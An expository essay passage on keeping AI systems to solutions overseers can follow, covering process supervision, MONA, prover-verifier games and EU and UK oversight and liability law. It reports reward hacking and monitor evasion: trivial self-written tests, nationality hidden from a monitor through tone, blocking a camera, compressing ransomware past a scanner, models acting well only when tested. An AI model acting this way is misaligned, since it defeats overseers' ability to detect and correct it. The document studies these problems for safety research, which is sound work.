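The harm from a failure must also be limited and reversible. After 3,000 trials without a failure, an amplifier could still fail once in every 1,000 uses. That may be acceptable if each failure drops a phone call, but not if it stops a car's radar from detecting a pedestrian. When failures do little harm, the manufacturer can treat early sales as further trials and withdraw the product if too many customers complain.

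Test results are a reliable guide only while conditions stay close to those of the tests, and using a system can change those conditions. If doctors had sent asthma patients home because of the pneumonia network's predictions, those patients would no longer have received the care that made the predictions accurate. Regulators can reduce this risk by approving a system only for the task it was tested on, much as they approve a drug for particular diseases, and by requiring developers to keep measuring its accuracy. A monitor like the drone's can also help if it can measure the condition that changes.

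Finally, the system must not behave differently because it is being tested. An amplifier that receives the same signal at the same temperature and voltage will do the same thing on a bench as in a phone. But Charles Ofria's evolving programs stopped copying themselves when he tested them, and language models can pick up far subtler signs of a test. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, three million clean trials can't rule out that it will misbehave often in use. The overseer would need evidence from real use or from inside the model.

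## Should AI systems be held to solutions their overseers can follow?

Proof, AI assistance and testing are ways to judge whatever a system produces. A developer could instead train the system to stick to solutions its overseers can follow. This would rule out solutions whose harms people can't recognise, but also good solutions they can't follow. Whether that is worthwhile depends partly on how much the training reduces performance, which researchers have measured for several versions of the idea.

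### Marking the working as well as the answer

A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets 1/4. The answer is right, but the method fails for nearly every other fraction, and a teacher who marks only answers would reward it. Training a model on final answers alone, called outcome supervision, can reward faulty reasoning in the same way. Process supervision instead scores each step.

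Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two kinds of feedback on school-level problems. Models trained with either kind gave similar numbers of wrong answers, but they differed in how often they reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. Among solutions with the right answer, 12.4% contained at least one mistake for the best model that learned only from final answers, compared with 3.8% for a model that learned from human-written solutions and people's judgements of each step. These numbers are rough, because the people who looked for mistakes often disagreed. If a mistake counts only when both raters saw it, the figures are 2.1% and 0.5%, and if one rater is enough, they are 22.8% and 7.1%.

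*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used harder problems and far more labels. People judged about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, and a reward model was trained to predict their judgements. It scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct, so a ten-step solution with a 95% probability for each step scored about 60%. The reward model then picked one of many solutions that a language model had written for each problem, and its picks were correct for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On more than 200 recent exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, its picks were correct 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers.

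In this case, accuracy improved when the team favoured reasoning that people endorsed. But they used the reward model only to choose among finished solutions and didn't train the language model to score well on it, so the experiment couldn't show whether a model trained that way would learn to write steps that merely looked correct.

Labels from people are expensive, and later researchers found ways to train models step by step without them. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes one called Math-Shepherd. A model finishes a partial solution several times, and the latest step's score is the share of attempts that reach the known answer. If six of eight attempts succeed, the step scores 0.75. Nobody has to read the step, so training can reward steps that no person could follow.

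Reward models for steps also make errors, as learned evaluators usually do, and *VeriGate* (2026) notes that models trained directly against them can exploit those errors without reasoning any better. Some researchers therefore replace the learned judge with fixed checks. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes checking each operation against a declared description of its inputs and outputs. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) compares each claim with the rules of the subject or the output of a program that can work out the answer. Such checks are harder to fool, but someone has to be able to write them, and like reward models, they don't require a person to understand the reasoning.

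### Looking only one step ahead

A system can earn good marks for every step and still use the early ones to prepare an exploit. Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), a training method from Google DeepMind, is meant to remove the incentive to do this. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, set its objective beside that of ordinary reinforcement learning:

- Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest expected total of rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …, up to the end of the task.
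- MONA favours the action with the highest rₜ + Aₜ.

Here rₜ is the reward for the current step, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Aₜ is the overseer's approval, her estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. She must give it without seeing how the action turns out. The system can still learn plans with many steps, but training encourages a step only if it earns an immediate reward or looks useful to her.

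In one of the paper's test environments, a language model writes both a program and the tests for it. One task is to decide whether a triangle with given side lengths is isosceles, meaning at least two are equal.

1. The model writes ten tests, each with three side lengths and the correct answer.
2. A second model scores whether the tests are valid and correct, but not whether they cover the problem.
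3. The first model writes the program, and its reward depends on how many of its own tests the program passes.
4. The researchers run the program on separate, better tests that play no part in the training.

The model can cheat by making every triangle in its tests isosceles. These tests are correct, but a program that always answers "yes" passes all of them. Suppose thorough and trivial tests both earn 0.1 for the first step. A program that passes six of ten thorough tests then earns another 0.6, while one that passes every trivial test earns another 1. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the trivial tests because it uses the total reward, which is 1.1 for trivial tests and 0.7 for thorough ones. MONA uses only the first step's reward, which is 0.1 either way, so it doesn't favour the trivial tests.

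That is roughly what happened over ten training runs with each method. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced simple tests and high rewards, but the programs did badly on the separate tests. MONA earned less reward but produced better programs, although both methods used the same scores for each step. The experiment is somewhat artificial because the researchers had to tell the model to be a bad programmer so that it had room to improve.

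In another environment, a model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers had made up the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right decision, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model never named the nationality, but it described the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one, and this difference in tone affected its later decision. With MONA, changing the nationality made almost no difference to the decision.

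The hidden signal came back when the researchers calculated approval differently. They had a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision and used the result as the approval, instead of asking whether the rewritten application looked good. This again rewarded text that revealed the applicant's nationality. An overseer who approves a step because it led to a good score no longer limits the system to steps she understands.

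Approval that doesn't depend on results can also be hard to provide. In a third environment, a simulated agent earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole, and could earn it twice by blocking a camera. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it cheated 91.5% of the time. With MONA, it never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time, but the approval came from a program that could already do the task properly.

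*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced that program with one that learned from examples which actions to approve. In the best run, the agent still never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. This may be mostly because it was trained for only about 1,500 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. The result does show that an agent may never cheat because it has learned very little.

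### Writing for a weaker reader

MONA restricts which steps a system learns to take. A developer can also train a system to explain its answers so that they are easier to check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows why this might be necessary. The researchers rewarded a model only for correct answers to school mathematics problems. Its solutions grew longer, worked through the same problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right.

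OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) describes an experiment in which 75 people had 45 seconds to judge each solution. They made nearly twice as many errors on a heavily trained model's solutions as on less optimised ones.

To make solutions clearer, the team set up a game between a large model, called the prover, and a verifier whose initial training used about a thousandth as much computing power.

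1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The prover plays one of two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earns a reward for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.
3. The researchers add the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training data and start another round.

A trick that works on the verifier in one round is therefore less likely to work in the next. Over the rounds, people also became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they judged them about as well as they judged the model's solutions from before this training, even though the prover got more problems right.

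Training a model with a prover-verifier game to make its solutions easier to follow lost about half of the improvement in accuracy that training for correct answers alone would have brought. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax". Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the accuracy at 60% with the game and 80% without it.

The game also depends on choosing a suitable verifier. Training became unstable with one ten times smaller, and a verifier as large as the prover didn't get harder to fool. There is less evidence that people become better at spotting deliberate mistakes. In a pilot study, ten people found the sneaky prover's errors harder to spot in later rounds, but they judged the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness could have affected the result.

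Kim and Lee used two models to try to avoid the accuracy lost by training one model both to solve problems and to make its solutions easy to check. A solver trains only to get the right answer, and a translator rewrites its solution for the verifier without changing the answer. When the solver is wrong, training penalises the translator for making the solution unusually convincing. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right, and the translated solutions were correct for 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for their version of the original game.

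This improvement seems to have almost no downside, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. They also used small models and suggest that the original game may have done badly partly because the prover couldn't reason before writing its solution. Still, separating the search for a solution from its explanation makes sense in mathematics, where Maksym Radziwiłł reportedly did something similar by hand for the quasi-Riemann proof.

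A translator can help only if there is a clear argument behind the solution. If overseers had to understand a chip layout before approving it, they would have to reject the University of Southern California's unexplained radio chips, however well the chips performed.

### What would happen to move 37?

If DeepMind had let AlphaGo play only moves that a human expert approved in advance, the expert might well have rejected move 37. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA would make such a move difficult, if not impossible, to learn, because people lacked the foresight behind it.

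The restricted program could still play better than its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval accurately measures how well an expert would do from each position, MONA does at least as well as the expert. In Go, the program would choose the move that gave the expert the best chance of winning if she played the rest of the game. But AlphaGo chose move 37 based on how it would play afterwards. If the expert didn't know how to follow that move up, her chances might be better after an ordinary move, and the restricted program would choose that instead.

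DeepMind had no good reason to accept this loss. A Go player's goal is to win, so a strange move that wins can't be specification gaming, and one that fails only loses a game. The expert could also have a strong program play on from the position before she decided whether to approve the move. Her approval would then depend on results, which undermines MONA when the reward is flawed, but the reward in Go has no flaw to exploit.

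The restriction makes more sense when the evaluator might be wrong and a mistake would do a lot of damage. Suppose a company receives 200 proposals that its engineers can't follow. If 199 of them would each save £1 million and the other would cause £500 million of damage, rejecting them all gives up £199 million to avoid losing £500 million. If the bad proposal would cause only £50 million of damage, the company should accept them all. In practice, a company rarely knows how many proposals are bad or how much damage they could do. This is a reason to apply the restriction strictly where harm would be irreversible, and to rely on tests where a failure would do little damage.

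Sometimes the restriction has very little downside. The fusion reactor's physicists could have barred the controller from using the wrong coils in advance, and the controller still trained successfully without those coils.

### Would developers accept the cost?

A company that restricts its system to solutions overseers can follow may lose customers to one that doesn't. A system that is 60% accurate gets twice as many answers wrong as one that is 80% accurate, and few customers who want only the right answer would pay for the less accurate system.

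Supporters can point out that a restricted system's lower score means worse performance only if the evaluator measures performance properly. In the programming experiment, MONA earned less reward but wrote better programs, and a customer who saw the results of the separate tests would have preferred it. But the researchers had those tests because they already knew what a good program should do. Without such tests, the unrestricted system looks better, and its developer can advertise the higher score.

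In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues considered MONA probably unnecessary for the systems of the time, because developers could notice bad behaviour and correct the reward. They therefore did not ask companies to adopt it immediately. METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cheating was easy to see, partly fits this view. But a developer who waits until cheating is hard to see may not know when that has happened.

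Farquhar and colleagues do see a case for using MONA earlier in applications where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and the developer doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all. In their example, an agent trained to make money starts sending ransomware by email. A scanner detects the malicious code, and the developer penalises the agent each time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent might learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. With MONA, even an overseer who had never thought of this trick would give compression no extra approval, because it wouldn't look useful to her.

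A developer could hold an agent that controls payments to solutions its overseers can follow and leave its chess program unrestricted. Limiting the restriction this way makes it easier to accept, but doesn't help much if rivals compete over the same high-stakes product. A company that thinks the restriction is worthwhile may still drop it for fear of losing the market, unless its rivals have to adopt it too.

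### Steps that only look sound

An overseer may also approve a step because it seems clear, without understanding it, much as Jiaxin Wen's evaluators accepted convincing wrong answers. MONA doesn't solve this problem. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the system still has an incentive to make its current action look better than it is. In the programming environment, for example, it could write a program that contains the expected answers to its tests instead of solving the problem. Because this takes only one step, restricting the system to looking one step ahead doesn't prevent it.

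They reply that people can usually detect a trick in one step more easily than a trick spread over many, and they advise developers to make each step no larger than an overseer can judge accurately. The rule is sensible, but some decisions are hard to divide into steps that can be judged separately. An engineer who approves a chip layout one pixel at a time can follow every change and still not know what the finished pattern will do.

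Overseers can also spend longer on approval during training than they could in ordinary use, and can get help from a team of researchers or a prediction market (where people bet on outcomes). But these helpers may not report everything they notice. Farquhar and colleagues describe traders who notice the hidden clue to nationality in a loan application. The traders correctly predict that the application will earn a high reward, and the overseer raises her approval without learning why.

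The sneaky role in Kirchner's game addresses the problem more directly, because the verifier practises on solutions a model designed to mislead it. A person could train the same way. But the researchers had to know which solutions were wrong, and they might not know that for a new reactor design or a climate plan.

Even if the overseer judges every step correctly in isolation, the steps may add up to something harmful. Suppose an agent runs a chemical plant and asks to raise the pressure limit by 1%. This increases output, and the plant can easily tolerate it. After 70 such increases, the limit has doubled.

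MONA helps if the agent would otherwise have learned to make small requests as part of a plan to reach a dangerous pressure, because training no longer rewards an early step for what it makes possible later. Farquhar and colleagues say that this removes an incentive but does not guarantee safety. A system may reach the same result by accident, or pursue a plan it picked up elsewhere in its training. The chemical plant can reach a dangerous pressure without any plan, because each increase earns approval by raising output, so an agent that looks only one step ahead will keep asking. To stop it, the overseer has to compare each request with the plant's original limit as well as the previous day's.

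## Can the law's demand for meaningful human oversight be met?

A law could require every company in a market to limit its AI systems to solutions people can follow, so that none would lose customers by doing so. Existing laws don't require this, but some do require that a person can oversee the system or takes a meaningful part in its decisions.

### The EU AI Act

The most detailed requirement is in Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024. Under the current text, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, companies must design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who do this job must be able to:

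1. understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to notice faults and unexpected behaviour
2. stay aware of automation bias
3. interpret the system's output correctly
4. decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
5. intervene, or stop the system in a safe state.

An overseer could arguably meet all five requirements without knowing why a particular output is right. To interpret a credit score correctly, for example, she may only need to know what it predicts and how often it is wrong. The article therefore doesn't clearly rule out solutions that humans can't understand. It also doesn't define "effectively". Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues expect that courts will have to define it (*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, 2024).

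A system is high-risk if it is one of certain regulated products or a safety component of one, or if its purpose falls within one of eight listed areas, which include education, employment and essential services such as credit. A program that lays out radio chips would probably fall outside these categories, even if its designs were very strange. Classification can be difficult, though. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, cite a study in which experts couldn't conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI.

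Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect for the eight listed areas on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it that July. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for those areas and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in technical standards and national supervision. It also weakened a related duty. Companies previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they only have to support staff in learning about it.

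Most duties in Article 14 fall on the company that provides a system, not the one that uses it. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the provider must design oversight measures, but the user has no clear duty to put them into practice. The user does have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this focus on providers neglects how a system's design and the setting where people use it can cause automation bias.

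### Automated decisions about individuals

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, when a law authorises it, or when the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still give their point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

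A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates scores automatically and sells them to lenders. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant might not be able to find out how the score was calculated, because the lender usually doesn't know.

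In February 2025 the court considered what explanation people can demand. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula would not be enough, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the result might be.

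The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means evaluating people by automated analysis of their data. The Act sets no standard for how well someone must understand an output for their involvement to be meaningful, though ministers can add rules on this. It also lets companies automate more decisions than before, as long as they inform the people affected and give them a chance to respond, reach a human and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

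The EU has also considered relaxing Article 22. In November 2025 the Commission proposed clarifying that a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision instead. A draft compromise among member states dropped this proposal, according to *The Digital Omnibus* by EDRi, a digital rights group that opposed the change. In mid-2026 the law firm DLA Piper reported that the wider package of privacy changes was still going through the legislative process. So Article 22 had not changed by then, although the EU had finished amending the AI Act.

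### What makes oversight effective?

None of these laws gives a general account of when a person's involvement makes a difference. Sterz and colleagues propose one, based on the idea that oversight's main purpose is to reduce risk. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions.

- **Causal power:** She can change what the system does, or at least its effects. A stop button that doesn't work is only a "pseudo-option", and so is an objection that the organisation always ignores.
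- **Epistemic access:** She knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose an action that would reduce it. She doesn't need perfect knowledge.
- **Self-control:** She can decide on an action and carry it out. An exhausted overseer may lack this, and so may one whose job is so dull that nobody could keep paying attention.
- **Fitting intentions:** She wants to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to other people's interests.

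On their account, the first three conditions are also what makes a person morally responsible for something, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with the right intentions. The conditions are matters of degree, and the degree required depends on the job. An overseer of a factory robot may need to stop it within milliseconds, while someone who reviews university applications can take longer.

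Most of Article 14's list fits this scheme. Overriding and stopping a system require causal power and self-control, while understanding the system and interpreting its output give an overseer epistemic access. The list contains little about intentions. It also omits the system's inputs, which Sterz and colleagues think can be as important to understand as its outputs.

### A loan refused for an unexpected reason

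Suppose Elena applies for a €10,000 loan. The bank's AI system recommends refusing it, and Martin, a credit officer, makes the final decision. The system has found that borrowers who pay their electricity bills in several small instalments and have changed banks in the past year default 12% of the time, compared with 4% for other borrowers. No credit officer would have thought of this combination, and Martin sees only the recommendation.

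Martin has causal power if the bank will honour his decision to approve the loan. If his manager reverses every approval, approval is only a pseudo-option. He has self-control if he is alert and has, say, half an hour for the case. His intentions are probably suitable too, unless the bank cuts his bonus for every default but not for every good customer he turns away.

Epistemic access is the condition that fails. Elena has a steady income and no missed payments, so Martin would normally approve her application. He can't tell whether the system has made a mistake or found a real risk that he would have overlooked.

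Now suppose the bank tells both of them about the pattern, which they can follow even though it was unanticipated. Telling them might satisfy the court's test in the Dun & Bradstreet case, and it would help Elena a good deal. She might show that the electricity account belongs to the previous tenant, or explain that she pays in instalments because her employer pays her weekly.

Martin still needs evidence about other borrowers to know whether the pattern is a good reason to refuse Elena. If only 20 of the 500 weekly-paid borrowers who fitted the pattern defaulted, and the default rate was also 4% among borrowers who didn't fit it, he would have a good reason to approve the loan. He would also need to know whether most people who fit the pattern have a disability or belong to a particular ethnic group, because refusing them on that basis could be unlawful discrimination. He can't learn either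 of these things from an explanation of how the system reached its decision about Elena.

If the bank refuses everyone who fits the pattern, it also stops learning how many of them would have repaid. It could keep checking by approving a small random share of them, though it would have to accept some extra defaults.

An explanation would help Martin even less if the system had combined 3,000 details in a way that nobody could summarise. The bank might still be able to tell Elena that she would have got the loan with another €200 of monthly income. That would help her plan her next application, but Martin would learn almost nothing about whether the refusal was justified.

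The AI Act adds its own right to an explanation, set out in the European Commission's *Article 86*. Elena could ask the bank to explain the role the system played and the main elements of the decision. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that such explanations must let people challenge a decision effectively. It isn't clear when Elena could use this right. The EU did not postpone Article 86, but the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying those start in December 2027.

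Martin doesn't have to be the only overseer, though. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which people monitor a system's results over many cases, often for days or weeks, and can retrain or redesign it. The paper adds a third layer for people who enforce laws and contracts. An analyst who tracks thousands of loans could find that the pattern doesn't hold for people with weekly pay. The bank as a whole might then have the epistemic access Martin lacks, provided someone passes the finding on to him.

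### Does a human overseer make a bad system look safe?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. He examined 41 policies from around the world and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight required. In his view, such rules give officials a reason to adopt flawed systems, because a person is supposed to catch the errors, and they let the organisation blame that person when something goes wrong. In Elena's case, the bank could say that Martin made the decision, even though he had no way to judge the recommendation.

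Gaube and colleagues share part of this concern, warning that badly designed oversight can give people responsibility without the real ability to prevent harm. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment that suggests people notice when they are in this position. Participants oversaw a system involved in a drone crash, and those who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. The experiment measured what people felt, so it doesn't settle who deserved the blame.

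Green would replace oversight by individuals with a review by institutions before anyone uses the system. A public agency would first have to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision and provide evidence that people can oversee it as proposed. The public could then review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with approval.

A bank could apply the same idea by giving its credit officers 1,000 old applications with known outcomes, including 100 where the system's recommendation was wrong. If the officers corrected only 15 of the 100 wrong recommendations and reversed 60 correct ones, the bank would know, before it refused Elena, that their review was not a safeguard. It would then have to improve the review, or limit or drop the system.

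Current EU law includes only part of this. Gardhouse and colleagues note that providers mostly judge for themselves whether their systems comply, and don't need a regulator's approval before selling them. Lenders will have to assess how AI credit scoring affects fundamental rights before they use it, but this duty doesn't cover many other high-risk uses, such as software for managing employees.

A review in advance can also miss problems. If the bank retrains its system every month, the pattern involving electricity bills might not appear until a year after the review. The reviewers could require new tests after every major change, but they would still be testing only for problems that someone had thought of.

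### The case for keeping a person

Sterz and colleagues advise against dismissing human oversight altogether, partly because people sometimes catch a machine's errors. In one study they cite, staff who screened calls to a US child-welfare hotline were less likely to follow a risk score when a technical fault had made it wrong. The staff had other information about the families, so they could form their own view.

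A person can also be useful without being able to judge the system's prediction. Elena can explain that she gets paid weekly, but this will only matter if somebody at the bank can listen to her and reject the recommendation. Hearing appeals is more manageable than checking every output. Martin might hear 30 appeals for every 1,000 decisions, and each applicant would bring information that the system may not have had.

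Elena may also want somebody to answer for the decision. If Martin has to give her a reason, he can't just say that the computer refused her, and he may notice that he doesn't have a better one. But if he has to give reasons only when he disagrees with the system, the duty can make him less likely to question it. Sterz and colleagues warn that overseers who must write a report after every override may accept an output they doubt because they can't explain what is wrong with it. The bank could avoid this by asking Martin for reasons whether or not he agrees with the system.

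Appeals don't protect people who never appeal. An applicant who doesn't know that her electricity payments counted against her may assume the refusal was fair. Green's proposal has a clear advantage here, because a review before use would protect her even if she never complained. Having a human hear appeals is therefore a poor reason to skip the review. But the review is no substitute for someone who can deal with cases the reviewers didn't think of.

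### When the system acts by itself

Suppose the bank replaces its scoring system with an AI agent. The agent collects Elena's records, decides to refuse the loan, sends her a letter and reports the refusal to a credit agency, while Martin supervises hundreds of cases at once. He now also has much less causal power, because another lender may have seen the report before he notices a problem, and reversing the decision in the bank's own records won't undo that.

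Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 14 fits agents badly because it assumes that people can follow what a system does in real time and stop or reverse it. An automatic shutdown requires someone to specify in advance what should trigger it, which is hard when an agent works in new situations. Undoing an agent's actions requires a safe earlier state to return to, and sometimes there isn't one.

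A stop button may not help much even when it works. In 2025 Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine, and Claude lost money by selling metal cubes below cost and giving employees steep discounts. A later version at the Wall Street Journal's offices lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. Anyone in charge could have switched it off, but the problem was many bad decisions adding up, and a single discount is hardly a reason to stop the system.

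Self-control also becomes harder to maintain, because people who approve one request after another stop paying attention. Mitchell and colleagues add that, because developers often train models on human feedback, a careless approval may teach a future model that a bad action was acceptable. They recommend making users slow down at important points, rotating overseers before they tire, and training them to recognise signs of fatigue. They also complain that governance rules list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether anyone can realistically do it at each decision.

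One remedy would be to let the agent gather records freely but require Martin's approval before it sends a refusal or reports it to the credit agency. He would then have two decisions to make per refusal instead of dozens, and could make them before the harm was done. The bank would lose some of the speed it bought the agent for, a drawback that Gardhouse and colleagues say applies to overseeing agents generally. Martin would still need evidence about the pattern to make those decisions well.

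### Who is liable for harm nobody foresaw?

On Sterz and colleagues' account, Martin isn't morally responsible for a harm he had no way to recognise. The bank or the system's developer may be, if they could have discovered the problem and prevented it. Legal liability is a separate question that depends on the kind of claim.

Foreseeability matters in a negligence claim, which is why Scherer worried about machines that produce unexpected solutions. But courts don't always require the exact course of events to have been foreseeable. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a 1963 British case, workers left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole and was severely burned in an explosion that nobody could have expected. The House of Lords still held the workers' employer liable, because it was foreseeable that a child might get burned.

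The same reasoning could apply to a machine-designed radio chip in a car's radar. The manufacturer might not know which part of the chip's pattern would fail, or why, but it could easily foresee that the radar might fail and the car might then hit someone. So the defence that an AI system caused an injury in a way too novel to predict is weaker than it first appears, at least when the type of injury is familiar.

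Product liability doesn't depend on carelessness. A new EU directive, which covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume either point once the person has shown that it is likely. That should help in cases involving AI agents, because harm can result from a combination of a model, outside tools and the setting in which a company uses them, as Gardhouse and colleagues explain.

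The directive gives manufacturers a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. A manufacturer couldn't use this defence just because nobody had anticipated or understood the design. If the radar chip fails below 10°C, an ordinary test in a cold chamber would have revealed the defect, even if no engineer could explain it. The defence covers only defects that nobody could have checked for when the product went on sale, and in those cases the injured person may have to bear the loss.

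It seems unfair that she should bear the loss from a risk the manufacturer chose to take and expected to profit from. Member states can remove the defence for some kinds of product. But if they do, insurers would find it hard to price a risk that nobody can detect, so manufacturers might withhold useful products as well as dangerous ones.

Elena couldn't use the directive in any case, because it covers injury, damaged property and lost data, not the cost of a refused loan. She could claim compensation under the GDPR, but only if the bank or a credit agency had broken the GDPR's rules, for example by refusing to explain an automated decision. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to prove fault in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025. If the bank gave her a proper explanation, heard her appeal and still refused her because of a pattern that didn't hold in her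 case, it might owe her nothing, unless the refusal was unlawful discrimination.
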